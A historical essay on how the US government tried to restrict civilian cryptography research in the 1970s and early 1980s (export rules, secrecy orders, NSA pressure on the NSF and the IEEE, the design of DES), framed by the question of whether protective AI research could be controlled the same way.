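# Encryption as a munition, and whether protective AI research could be controlled the same way

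## Background: encryption, weapons law and protective AI research

Encryption scrambles information so that only the holder of a secret key can read it. Banks use it for payments and armies use it for orders. From the 1970s to the late 1990s, the United States government tried to restrict its spread. Officials warned researchers about publishing, put secrecy orders on patent applications, and required a licence to export most encryption products. The licence fell under arms law because the State Department kept encryption on the United States Munitions List, its list of arms and military items, even though encryption does not injure anyone and mostly keeps messages private.

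Like encryption, some research on artificial intelligence (AI) is protective. It aims to make AI systems safer or to defend computers against attack. If a government decided this work was too useful to share with rivals, it might use the legal controls it once applied to encryption, most of which are still law in some form.

### Ciphers, keys and who understood them

A cipher is a rule for turning a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext, and back again. The Caesar cipher moves every letter three places along the alphabet, so that A becomes D and B becomes E. Anyone who learns this rule can read every message, so a better design separates the rule from a secret key. For example, two correspondents could reveal that they shift letters along the alphabet but keep the distance secret. That distance is the key, and they can change it every day.

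Because there are only 25 possible shifts, an eavesdropper can try them all. Modern ciphers prevent this with long keys, measured in bits (binary digits). Each added bit doubles the number of keys to try. The government adopted the Data Encryption Standard for civilian use in 1977. Its 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values.

Because the rule is separate from the key, publishing a good cipher doesn't harm its users. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, the Stanford researchers Diffie and Hellman (1976) trace this principle to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in the 1880s that correspondents should suffer no inconvenience if an enemy learns their system. A government that wants the method kept secret must therefore have a reason other than protecting those users, usually to stop other people from having a cipher as good.

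For a long time, encryption was fairly easy to control. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), cryptography (the study of ciphers) was largely confined to the National Security Agency (NSA) until the 1970s. A small commercial market existed, but the most advanced techniques were classified and served mainly soldiers, diplomats and spies. Johnson (1998), in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, an internal NSA history since declassified, says this was because only governments could pay for serious work. Demand was also low. Bobby Inman, who took over the NSA in 1977, told Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in *Stanford Magazine* that governments were the main buyers of encryption equipment in the 1970s and that the only other early customers were drug dealers.

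The term "monopoly" needs some qualification. In the late 1940s, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories openly published work that put the mathematics of cryptography on an academic footing. Diffie and Hellman also point out that amateurs had invented many of the best cipher designs, including the rotor machine, which four of them invented independently. The professionals' great advantage was in breaking ciphers. Even so, Diffie and Hellman described a "nearly total government monopoly" that had discouraged outsiders from taking part.

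Computers changed who wanted encryption. In 1971, according to Johnson, Lloyds Bank in London asked IBM how to secure cash dispenser transactions, and IBM set up a group to develop encryption for banks. Lloyds had a legitimate need and the money to pay for a solution, but no intelligence agency had the job of serving such customers.

### The two jobs of the NSA

The NSA has two missions. A page on its website, archived in 2004, describes them as securing American signals and information systems and gathering intelligence from those of the country's adversaries. The NSA now calls these missions cybersecurity and signals intelligence.

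While good ciphers stayed inside government, the two missions were mostly compatible. Martin Hellman conceded this in a 1977 memo that Corrigan-Gibbs describes, noting that during the Second World War the Allies used secret discoveries to strengthen their own ciphers and denied the Axis the same benefit. The agency could use what it learned from breaking foreign codes in American equipment, which only friendly users had.

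This arrangement breaks down once a strong cipher appears in a journal, which anyone can read. An American bank can use the cipher to protect its transfers, which serves the agency's protective mission. But a foreign ministry can use it to protect its cables, and the agency's codebreakers lose a source. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs the worry was that foreign countries would adopt ciphers that made their traffic exceedingly hard to read. Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, had a broader fear in 1979. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the agency's own history centre, quotes him as saying that the "surest hardship" would be the growing education of the world at large.

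People inside the NSA disagreed about which of its missions should give way. Johnson records that when the agency debated helping with a civilian encryption standard, one side adopted a view that the veteran codebreaker Frank Rowlett had held since the war: securing one's own communications matters more in the long run than exploiting the enemy's. That side had a good case on national-security grounds alone, since a country whose banks and factories run on computers has a lot to lose from weak ciphers. But an intelligence agency notices at once when it loses a foreign source, while the break-ins that a public cipher prevents leave no trace.

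### What Diffie and Hellman published in 1976

Until 1976, every practical cipher required both parties to have the same key before they could talk privately, and somebody had to deliver it by courier or registered mail. This works for an embassy, which knows in advance whom it will write to, but not for a large computer network. Among n users there are (n² − n)/2 possible pairs, so a network of 1,000 people would need 499,500 keys for every pair to communicate privately. Diffie and Hellman argued that it was unrealistic to expect businesses to wait for a courier each time two strangers wanted to deal.

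They proposed a way for two people to create a shared secret key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they say. It relies on a calculation that is easy to do and, as far as anyone knew, very hard to undo. A computer raises a number to some power, divides the result by a prime and keeps only the remainder, which it can do quickly even with huge numbers. Mathematicians call the task of working backwards from the remainder to the power the discrete logarithm problem.

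In the lecture slides *Diffie-Hellman Key Exchange*, Young works through the method with numbers small enough to check by hand. The two parties are called Alice and Bob by convention.

1. Alice and Bob agree openly on a prime, 23, and a base, 5.
2. Alice picks a secret exponent, 6. She computes 5⁶ = 15,625, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder, which is 8. She sends Bob the 8.
3. Bob picks a secret exponent, 15. The remainder of 5¹⁵ on division by 23 is 19, and he sends Alice the 19.
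4. Alice raises Bob's number to her own secret power. The remainder of 19⁶ is 2.
5. Bob does the same with Alice's number. The remainder of 8¹⁵ is also 2.

Alice and Bob now both hold the number 2, which neither of them sent. Their answers match because the order of the two exponents makes no difference. Each has computed 5 to the power 6 × 15, or 5⁹⁰, and taken the remainder. They can use the result as the key to an ordinary cipher.

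The eavesdropper has 23, 5, 8 and 19. To get the key, she must find the exponent that turns 5 into 8, and here she can just try them in turn. The remainders are 5, 2, 10, 4, 20 and 8, so she succeeds on the sixth attempt. With large numbers, this would take far too long. For a prime of about 200 bits, Diffie and Hellman estimated that the honest parties would need at most 400 multiplications for each calculation, while an eavesdropper using the best method they knew would need around 10³⁰ operations. Mathematicians have since found faster attacks, and Young suggests a prime of around 300 digits. Diffie and Hellman acknowledged that they had no proof of security, only a problem that looked hard and that they saw no way around.

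The paper also described a more ambitious idea, the public-key cryptosystem, in which each person publishes one key for locking messages and keeps a different key for unlocking them. Diffie and Hellman specified what such a system would have to do but had no practical example. In April 1977, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman (1977) supplied one in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-key Cryptosystems*. It soon became known as RSA, after their initials, and its security rests partly on the difficulty of finding two large primes from their product. They also showed that the owner of the private key can use it to "sign" a message, so that anyone can check the signature with the public key and nobody else can forge it.

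This was unwelcome news at the NSA. Bomgardner recounts that the agency and its British counterpart, whose staff had secretly found the same methods a few years earlier, considered the ideas classified. But according to Corrigan-Gibbs, the NSA acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had reached them without access to classified material. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, had paid for part of the work, but the government did not own the ideas, so officials who wanted to stop the next paper had to find some power over them.

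### Four routes to a privately made idea

The government had four routes, and they differ a good deal in what sets them off and whom they can reach.

Informal pressure is the simplest form of control. An official warns a researcher, asks for a delay, or hints at trouble over funding, but issues no binding order. In 1977, for instance, NSA employee Joseph Meyer warned a professional society by letter that planned papers on cryptography might break arms-export law. Such pressure needs no statute and leaves nothing for a court to review, but it works only on people who are frightened or willing to cooperate.

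Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office withholds a patent and issues a binding order forbidding the inventor to disclose the invention if an agency head believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found that the Patent Office had no power to challenge that opinion. George Davida, a University of Wisconsin professor who had applied for a patent on a cipher device, received a secrecy order in the late 1970s. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the order barred him from revealing the principles of his invention to anyone except federal agents. The weakness of secrecy orders is that they depend on a patent application, so the Patent Office cannot use them to stop someone who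 publishes without applying for a patent.

Classification is the executive's marking of information as secret, and it normally covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. President Carter's 1978 order made this limit explicit for private research. The House Committee on Government Operations quotes the order as saying that officials could not classify a product developed without classified information "until and unless the government acquires a proprietary interest" in it. Nuclear weapons are the major exception. The National Research Council explains that under the Atomic Energy Act, data about them is secret from its creation, even if a private scientist creates it without government money. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Congress had passed no such law for ciphers.

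The last route is the export licence. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), anyone who wants to export an item on the munitions list needs the State Department's permission. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods with both civil and military uses. Both sets of rules apply to ideas as well as goods, because they cover technical data, meaning information about a controlled item, and telling such information to a foreigner can count as an export. On a broad reading, a lecture in California could therefore need an arms licence if a foreign student were in the audience. In 1977, Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, reviewed the law for Hellman and found that export control was the only likely legal tool against the group's papers. Corrigan-Gibbs adds that it was unclear whether the First Amendment, which protects free speech, would allow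 a prosecution. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, took that issue to court in the 1990s.

### Protective AI research

An AI model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data, where older software follows rules that a programmer wrote out. "Protective AI research" here means work whose purpose is to make such systems safer or to defend against attack. Four kinds of work give the idea:

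- safety training, in which developers train a model further so that it refuses, say, to help a user build a weapon;
- interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings to find out how it arrives at its answers;
- misuse filters, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model replies, and block dangerous exchanges;
- tools that use AI to find flaws in software and repair them before an intruder gets in.

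Protective AI research is only partly like encryption, and the likeness varies from one kind of work to another. A cipher only conceals messages, and the government feared losing access to foreign messages it used to read. With a flaw-finding tool, the fear is of direct harm, because the same step that lets a defender repair a hole also shows an attacker where it is. A good cipher stays secure after its design is published, as Kerckhoffs demanded, but a misuse filter may not, since someone who can study it at leisure may learn how to evade it. With interpretability research, it is harder to see what a rival would gain at the owner's expense, unless understanding a model also helps people build a stronger one.

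So "protective" describes what a technique is for, not everything people can do with it. American officials in the 1970s and after never denied that encryption protects people, but they restricted it because it also protected the wrong people. Whether a government can control a defensive technique as a weapon is partly a legal question about how far each of the four routes extends to work that private people do and want to publish. It is also a practical question about whether control keeps the technique from adversaries at all, and how much protection the country gives up at home by trying.

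## Why a government would keep a protective technique secret

A good cipher protects whoever uses it, and most of the NSA's objections to open research followed from that. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an appendix to that year's National Academy of Sciences report, lists the government's worries. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the NSA would have difficulty breaking, or realise that their existing ciphers were weak. Publication might also reveal knowledge that endangered America's own codes, a particular risk when explaining a defence requires describing the attack it counters. These are separate arguments, and some have better evidence than others.

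### Losing an adversary's messages

Breaking a foreign cipher yields a lot of intelligence for little risk. David Boak of the NSA explained why in internal lectures dated July 1981, which the Department of Defense has since released. A codebreaker works only on intercepted messages and doesn't have to bribe a clerk or steal a key. If the attack succeeds, the codebreaker can read everything sent in that cipher. This access ends when the target switches to a cipher the codebreaker can't break.

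The NSA partly accepted that its main enemy, the Soviet Union, already had good ciphers. But Boak warned his colleagues against thinking only of the Soviets, because some information of little use to Soviet cryptographers could be extremely valuable to other countries. By then a few American companies were selling cipher equipment to governments in Africa, South America and the Middle East. The agency worried most that open research by first-class American mathematicians would end up educating the countries whose messages it read.

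The best evidence that secrecy works came from the NSA's attempts to overcome Soviet secrecy. According to Boak's lectures, the agency was spending tens of millions of dollars and tens of thousands of hours trying to find out how the Soviets protected their communications. The Soviets had published practically nothing on the subject in more than thirty years. This had greatly delayed American codebreakers in some cases and defeated them in others.

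However, that evidence concerns the machines and procedures the Soviets used. A paper from Stanford offered foreign ministries a better design to copy, rather than describing an American military machine, and the NSA could only guess how many ministries would use it. Inman, the agency's director at the time, told Corrigan-Gibbs decades later that the academics' ideas had spread much more slowly than he expected. Less foreign traffic became unreadable than the agency had projected, and the damage was less dramatic than he had feared.

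### Telling others that their ciphers are weak

A foreign government can also benefit from a paper without copying anything in it. If the paper shows that a type of cipher can be broken, a government using that type can buy something better.

According to Johnson's internal NSA history, G Group, an NSA division whose targets included the Third World, feared that any public discussion of cryptography would make countries more aware of their cryptographic problems and might lead them to buy more secure equipment. It advised Inman to do nothing about the academics. The advice makes sense because an attempt to suppress a paper attracts news coverage, which reaches people who would never have read the paper.

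The same reasoning discouraged the NSA from being open about which ciphers were safe. Boak told his audience that the agency was not breaking the civilian Data Encryption Standard. If anyone asked whether it could, his answer was "I don't know; if I did I wouldn't tell you." A "no" would reveal an upper limit on the agency's ability and a "yes" a lower limit, and either would help opponents judge their own systems. The NSA did vouch for the standard and recommended it to the Federal Reserve Board for transferring funds. But outsiders had reason to be wary of this reassurance, because the agency would have kept quiet if it had broken the standard.

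### How a defence can give away an attack

Suppose a designer knows of an attack nobody else has found and builds a cipher to withstand it. Other experts will ask why the cipher is designed that way. Answering honestly would reveal the attack, and anyone who heard the answer could try it on older ciphers that lack the defence.

Ciphers stay in use for a long time, which makes this worse. Wallerstein reported that equipment the NSA was working on in 1982 was meant to stay in service through 2030, so its designers had to allow for almost fifty years of other people's advances in mathematics. Some machines still in use dated from shortly after the Second World War, and if the theory behind the newer designs got out, the agency would have to retire the older machines much sooner. The agency also liked to extend a machine's life with small modifications, and Wallerstein thought that faster publication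 would end this practice.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is the best-documented example of a defence that its makers would not explain. In 1973, the National Bureau of Standards asked industry for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. The response was poor, so the bureau asked again in 1974, and IBM submitted an improved version of Lucifer, a cipher designed for its own products. By then the NSA was closely involved, having given Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's group, a security clearance and brought him in to work with its staff.

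According to Johnson's history of the NSA, the agency hoped for a cipher that would resist every shortcut but might still be broken by brute force, which means trying every key on very expensive machinery. So it worked with IBM to strengthen the cipher's substitution tables, known as S-boxes, while trying to shorten the key. IBM's key had 64 bits and the NSA asked for 48. They settled on 56, which cut the number of possible keys by a factor of 256. A 48-bit key would have cut it by a factor of 65,536. Inman later described the aim to Corrigan-Gibbs as privacy against anyone except a country with a dedicated codebreaking effort.

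Outsiders saw a short key and eight tables of unexplained numbers. Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine with a million chips could try all the keys in about a day. Most participants at a government workshop in August 1976 were less alarmed. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), they estimated that a $10–12 million machine would take two to ten years to build, and then between six months and ten years to try all the keys. Machines did eventually break 56-bit keys by brute force, but in the 1970s people could reasonably disagree about when this would happen.

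Critics suspected that the tables contained a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages at will. A second workshop, in September 1977, concluded that the cipher was sound, but participants complained that they couldn't assess it fully because IBM had not shared all its design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA's tests had revealed sensitive information, which the agency had asked it not to discuss publicly.

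The Senate committee's staff found no tampering. They reported that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes. Johnson's NSA history describes a closer collaboration, so it is hard to tell how much of the S-boxes' strength came from the NSA. The critics were right that the agency had pushed for a shorter key but wrong to think that the S-boxes hid a trapdoor. The people who could have shown them there was no trapdoor had agreed not to do so.

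### What IBM knew in 1974

DES encrypts 64-bit blocks in sixteen rounds. Each round mixes part of the key into half of the block, feeds the result through the eight S-boxes, and combines the output with the other half. Each S-box turns six bits into four. Everything outside the S-boxes is simple enough to undo with algebra, so the cipher's strength depends on them.

An attacker cannot follow one message far through these rounds, because unknown key bits enter at every table. Differential cryptanalysis instead traces the difference between two messages. DES mixes in the key using XOR, which flips a message bit if the key bit is 1 and leaves it alone if the key bit is 0. The same key flips the same bits in both messages, so the difference between them stays the same whatever the key is. The S-boxes change the difference, but some changes are more likely than others. For one S-box, 32 pairs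 of inputs differ by the pattern 110100, and eight of those pairs produce outputs that differ by 0010. An even spread over the sixteen possible output differences would give only two. The attacker can therefore predict a likely difference after each round and chain the predictions. She gets the target machine to encrypt a great many pairs of messages with the right starting difference and looks for pairs whose ciphertexts differ as she predicted. These pairs have probably followed the predicted path, and she can use them to work out bits of the key.

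IBM's team had known this method since at least 1974 and called it the "T attack". In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994), who had helped design the S-boxes, published the team's design rules. One rule says that for any input difference, no more than eight of the 32 pairs may produce the same output difference, so an attacker who predicts the output difference is right at most a quarter of the time. Other rules force the attacker to make many such predictions at once. The chance that all of them are right is the product of their individual chances, so it quickly becomes tiny.

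Coppersmith also explained why the designers kept the rules secret. After discussions with the NSA, they concluded that publishing the rules would reveal the attack, which worked against many ciphers, and so weaken the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. Coppersmith was defending his own work and admitted to strong opinions about it, but good independent evidence supports his account, because two Israeli researchers had by then found the attack themselves.

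*Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) describes an attack that broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. The full sixteen-round cipher was much harder to break. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993), a book, describes an attack on the full cipher that needs about 140 trillion (2⁴⁷) messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted under the target's key. Coppersmith considered this infeasible in practice. The book also shows that almost any change to the structure of DES makes it much weaker, so that structure is unlikely to be the result of luck.

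The technique was as powerful as the designers believed. Biham and Shamir used it against versions of half a dozen other ciphers and against two hash functions, which condense a long message into a short fingerprint. The weakened designs came from friends as well as rivals. FEAL came from the Japanese company NTT, but Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, designed the cipher Khafre and the hash function Snefru, which was meant to be Xerox's secure hash function. IBM engineers knew of an attack that Merkle needed to guard against, but they could not warn him.

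### What the British knew before 1976

Britain kept a larger secret and gained less from it. In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, wrote two papers on encryption without a shared secret key. Their titles, given in The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*, call this "non-secret" encryption. Ellis had shown that it was possible but had no practical way to do it. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) recounts how Ellis's colleagues found two. In 1973, Clifford Cocks described what was essentially RSA, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson devised a method very similar to the Diffie-Hellman key exchange.

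GCHQ said nothing in public about its work on public-key cryptography until December 1997. It then put online the first of six papers that its staff had written between 1970 and 1987, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. In a message to a cryptography mailing list on 16 December, *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, Blaze (1997) called Ellis's account the most interesting paper he had seen in a while. Ellis had died less than a month earlier. *NY Times on history of public key crypto* (1997), an archived newspaper report, quotes a GCHQ spokesman who attributed the release to a government drive for openness. Outsiders had been using the methods for two decades by then, so the remaining secret was mostly who had thought of them first.

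Britain seems to have gained little from its head start. Schneier argues that GCHQ had the mathematics but missed its significance. An army sends keys down its chain of command, and soldiers, unlike businesses, rarely need to talk privately to strangers. He also says the British never thought of digital signatures. The first military device to use public-key methods, a secure telephone called the STU-III, arrived only in the 1980s.

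The NSA was slow to embrace public-key encryption too. In 1981, Boak was still warning colleagues that the sender couldn't decrypt her own message to check it, and that a leaked private key would expose every message its owner had already received. Both complaints were fair, but academics had still seen what the method was good for.

### Why one secret lasted longer than the other

Secrecy delays other people's knowledge of a technique until somebody finds it again. The table shows how long that took in each case.

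| Technique | Found in secret | Published by outsiders | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of encryption without a shared secret key | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | about 6 years |
| Method later known as RSA | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | about 4 years |
| Key exchange | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | about 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, July 1990 | about 16 years |

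These dates are approximate, and the last one depends on what counts as rediscovery. Coppersmith notes that some of the ideas were already present in 1988, when Bert den Boer broke a four-round version of FEAL. Sean Murphy also published the method in 1990, in an attack on a newer version of the same cipher. But even counting to 1988, the delay was fourteen years, more than twice as long as Ellis's idea stayed secret.

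The gap probably arose because many people had the problem that public-key cryptography solves. Even with GCHQ's solution secret, anyone who thought about connecting thousands of computers could see that couriers would never deliver all the keys. Differential cryptanalysis is of interest mainly to people who break ciphers or design them professionally. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen open researchers in all of cryptography in 1982, who published fewer than a hundred papers a year. Better security doesn't explain the gap, since neither IBM nor GCHQ seems to have leaked.

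The strength of DES probably also helped keep the attack secret. DES was the obvious cipher for an academic to attack, and its designers had made sure that this attack would do poorly against it. Someone who discovered the attack and tried it on full DES might have made little progress and moved on. Biham and Shamir say that FEAL motivated the first version of their attack. If this is right, the secret lasted until someone who didn't know it published a cipher without the defence, which was bound to happen once other companies started designing ciphers.

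Two cases can't establish a rule, and these two may not be typical, because historians can only measure the delay for a secret that somebody rediscovered and its keeper later admitted to. Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES his team had known about, and he refused to say. Agencies may have kept other techniques secret for much longer.

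### The cost of unprotected civilians

The case against secrecy also rests on national security. Wallerstein pointed out that as the country came to depend on electronic communication, foreign agents might cause economic chaos by altering the data in its computers. Strong encryption in ordinary businesses would be one defence against this. He wrote that "excessive secrecy" about cryptography could then itself harm national security. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, Hellman had made much the same point to Stanford's lawyer in 1977, calling inadequate commercial cryptography "an internal national security threat".

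Some people at the NSA shared this concern. The agency had discovered that the Soviets were collecting information on a large scale from the telephone calls of the American government and its defence contractors. In 1981, Boak acknowledged that most of the military's voice communications and nearly all of the rest of the government's were still unprotected. He described a school of thought that favoured cheap commercial equipment, even if it was less secure than the agency's own, because an opponent could otherwise listen at almost no cost. He added that this argument "does not mollify the conservative".

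The conservatives had a point, because publication protects people only if they use what researchers publish. Boak saw no rush to buy DES equipment, years after the government had endorsed the cipher. Slow adoption limited the harm to the NSA's codebreaking, but it also left American companies exposed. In the short run, publication may have done less harm than the agency feared and less good than the academics hoped.

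As more of the country's valuable information moved onto civilian computers, the case for sharing encryption grew stronger. Inman, who had once worried about foreign governments getting good ciphers, told Corrigan-Gibbs in 2014 that he would now want to know how quickly the researchers could supply systems to protect companies' information as well as the government's. He cited the theft of parts of the F-35 fighter jet's designs, which he blamed on weak encryption and poor computer security outside government.

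## Warnings, grant reviews and voluntary screening of papers, 1975 to 1982

In the late 1970s, Inman had few legal means of stopping a private researcher from publishing. He admitted this in a January 1979 speech that the House Committee on Government Operations later quoted at length. He called the government's legal resources for controlling private work on ciphers "sparse" and said he knew of no limit on publishing such work inside the United States or sending the publications abroad. So the pressure on researchers came mainly through letters, conversations and conditions on research money.

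### Joseph Meyer's letter

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, had published Hellman's papers and was organising a symposium at Cornell University for October 1977, where his group would present more work. That July, Joseph Meyer, a member of the society, wrote to E. K. Gannet, the secretary of its publications board, giving only his home address. Two reporters from *Science* magazine discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA.

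According to Corrigan-Gibbs, Meyer complained that IEEE groups were "publishing and exporting" articles on encryption, a field covered by the arms regulations. He claimed that the society and its authors might face prosecution under laws against arms trafficking, passing on atomic secrets and disclosing classified information. He didn't name Hellman but listed the journal issues containing Hellman's articles. Pierce (1984) adds in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that Meyer thought the society needed State Department licences before the symposium. Wilfully exporting without a licence carried a fine of up to $100,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

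Much of this had a weak legal basis. John Schwartz, Stanford's lawyer, thought that only the export rules might apply and that the group could lawfully go on publishing. But he couldn't promise that a prosecutor would agree, and he noted that Meyer, at least, read the law differently. Hellman remembered Schwartz telling him that Stanford would defend him in court but couldn't pay his fine or go to jail for him.

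Hellman had already tried to avoid this kind of trouble, but NSA staff wouldn't tell him which research areas to stay away from. Presumably a list would have revealed too much about the agency's own work.

Schwartz gave his opinion three days before the symposium. Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present their own papers, as graduate students usually do. Schwartz advised against it because the students weren't Stanford employees, so the university would find it harder to justify paying their legal bills, and because a long court case would be harder on a young PhD student than on a professor with tenure. Merkle and Pohlig at first wanted to go ahead anyway, but after talking to their families they agreed to let Hellman speak for them. They stood silently on stage while he presented their papers. In SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*, Hellman recalls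 explaining the arrangement to the audience and asking them to treat his words as the students' own.

The government took no action. Pierce writes that the letter sent a chill through the conference, but it didn't stop the Stanford papers. It may even have helped the researchers, as Hellman later recalled that the threat to publication put the press on their side. Interest in the subject was already high. RSA's inventors had received 7,000 requests for their technical report after *Scientific American* described the system that August.

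*Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), the public summary of a study by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, concluded that Meyer had acted on his own, as a member of the IEEE, and that no NSA official had prompted him. The committee's staff had interviewed people at both organisations, but the full study was classified, so outsiders couldn't check the reasoning. The summary also played down the NSA's part in designing DES, which is a reason for some caution. But Meyer wrote on Inman's first day as director, so an order from Inman seems unlikely.

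Whether Meyer had orders hardly mattered to the speakers, because he knew the field and the regulations were vague enough to make his interpretation possible. If the rules had been clear, Schwartz could have told the students to ignore the letter. The Senate committee found no government harassment of researchers, but it acknowledged that vague rules created an uncertainty that was bad for creative scholarly work.

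### The National Science Foundation's grants

The NSA had a better chance of influencing work that depended on government grants, because nobody has a right to a grant. In June 1975, a researcher told Fred Weingarten, a programme director at the National Science Foundation (NSF), that only the NSA could legally fund research in cryptography. Weingarten held up new grants in the field while he consulted the foundation's lawyers. They replied within a week that they could find no such statute. The NSA's own legal office didn't know of one either.

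The memos the House committee collected show that the claim came from an NSF grantee who also worked with the NSA, though Pierce attributes it to the agency itself. The memos don't show whether anyone at the agency prompted it.

On 20 April 1977, David Boak and Cecil Corry of the NSA visited Weingarten. Boak also lectured NSA staff on communications security, and Corry was a senior official in the same field. According to Weingarten's notes, they suggested that a presidential directive gave the agency "control" over all cryptographic work. He replied that he had checked nearly two years earlier and that no such directive applied to research. They dropped the subject, apart from remarking in passing that they would have to get a law passed.

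Weingarten agreed to send the NSA any proposals on cryptography he received. This was reasonable, since the foundation relied on expert reviewers and regarded the agency as the only part of the government with competent cryptologists. But he refused to accept secret reviews, which he described as "Don't support this but I can't tell you why."

Three weeks later, Corry wrote to Weingarten's superior, John Pasta, thanking him for his willingness to cooperate in considering the security implications of grant applications. Pasta told his own superiors that he had not agreed to this. He had accepted the NSA's staff only as technical reviewers and felt unqualified to judge security. In November he told Corry that the foundation would treat any comment from the agency as an ordinary review, keep it on file, and give the applicant an unsigned copy on request. This arrangement was of little use to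 an agency that wanted to block a proposal for secret reasons.

The agency's reviewers also had to recognise which proposals were threatening. They had approved an NSF application from Ronald Rivest, who used the money to develop RSA. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that, according to the agency's internal history, the reviewers missed the danger because the proposal was worded so generally.

In September 1978, the foundation's director, Richard Atkinson, suggested another solution. The NSA could start a small programme of unclassified university research, worth perhaps $2–3 million, and the foundation could then reduce its own spending in the area. Inman called the proposal "most attractive" but said his staff had preparatory work to do first. Atkinson wrote again in December to ask about progress. The NSA's programme didn't make its first award until the 1982 financial year.

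Before then, the two agencies had a more serious dispute. In July and August 1980, Inman wrote to the foundation about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA. According to Wallerstein, the NSA had decided that the likely results would do serious harm to national security if the researchers published them. It wanted to discuss providing the funding itself.

On 14 August, an NSF official called Adleman to tell him that the foundation wouldn't pay for parts of his project. When Adleman pressed him, the official would say only that it was an "interagency matter". Gina Kolata, who broke the story in *Science*, thought this was the first time the foundation had refused a researcher money for reasons unrelated to the merit of the proposal.

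Inman called Adleman the next day and said the NSA wanted to fund him. Inman told Kolata that the agency was ready to start making grants and that these two proposals would be good ones to start with. This explanation is friendlier than the one in his letters, though both could be true. Adleman worried about what would happen if the agency wanted to classify his work and he refused, and he said he wouldn't accept its money "in the present climate". Rivest was also worried, because Adleman was studying what makes a computation hard or easy, a basic question in computer science that matters well beyond ciphers.

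The foundation eventually funded Adleman in December 1980, on the condition that he notify it immediately of any results that might require classification and give it the option of reviewing them before he published. He had to hold back publication during the review, provided the government finished within sixty days. If the review led to classification, he had to help the government secure his notes and papers.

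This clause was a term of the grant, so the foundation could impose it without a new statute, but it bound only people who accepted the money. President Carter's 1978 order had removed the foundation's power to classify information. The order required agencies without that power to send sensitive information produced by their employees or contractors to an agency that could classify it, but it didn't mention grantees. President Reagan's order of April 1982 added grantees, but left them to judge first whether their results were sensitive.

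MIT, where Rivest worked, objected that the clause was against its policy and unnecessary, because it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. After negotiations, the foundation agreed to different wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981. The delay may not have harmed him much, because he had mistakenly applied for renewal a year early. A researcher without a powerful university behind them might have found it harder to bargain. In 1982, the National Academy of Sciences recommended limits on using contract clauses to control scientific information. According to a later summary by the National Research Council, the Academy reasoned that "security through secrecy" would chill science and weaken American technology enough to harm the country's security.

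The House committee had reviewed much of this history in 1980. It found "no law, policy or regulation" to support the NSA's claims of authority over research in public cryptography, and no evidence that private ideas about ciphers were born secret. It didn't try to determine whether the exaggerated claims came from deliberate policy or from individual employees. It advised the foundation to reject the agency's efforts to use national security as grounds for involving itself in cryptography grants.

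In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the NSA had not pressed the National Science Foundation to refuse grants. Two years later, in the dispute over Leonard Adleman's grant, the agency's intervention delayed funding for a few months.

The NSA may have had more influence over military funders. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, Inman persuaded the Office of Naval Research to coordinate its grants with the agency. Funding bodies often don't have to explain why they turn down a proposal, so it is hard to know how much research the coordination prevented.

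### Inman's case for talking

Inman had tried to get stronger powers. An internal panel gave him three options: do nothing, seek new legislation, or look for voluntary cooperation from companies and academics. The panel thought the damage was already too serious to do nothing. Inman seems to have tried legislation first, with a bill along the lines of the Atomic Energy Act. But Congress wanted to free American business from Pentagon restrictions, and the Carter administration wanted to protect individual rights and academic freedom. The NSA's internal history describes the bill as "dead on arrival".

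He then argued his case in public. In October 1978, he gave *Science* the first press interview by any director of the NSA and called for a "dialogue" with academics. He did this partly because his position was weak, but he also offered real concessions. In a January 1979 speech, he proposed that any restriction on publishing inside the country should cover only a central core of critical information. Under his proposal, the government would bear the burden of proof, need a court's approval, and promptly compensate people who lost money. Inventors under secrecy orders had much weaker protection, since no court had ever reviewed whether such an order was justified.

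Inman's evidence of harm was harder to assess because he couldn't describe it in public. At a House hearing in March 1980, he said that publication in the United States had already led to the loss of vital information, and that the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases. He also claimed that the government had already examined every idea the academics had come up with. The Committee on Government Operations pointed out that this was virtually impossible to prove.

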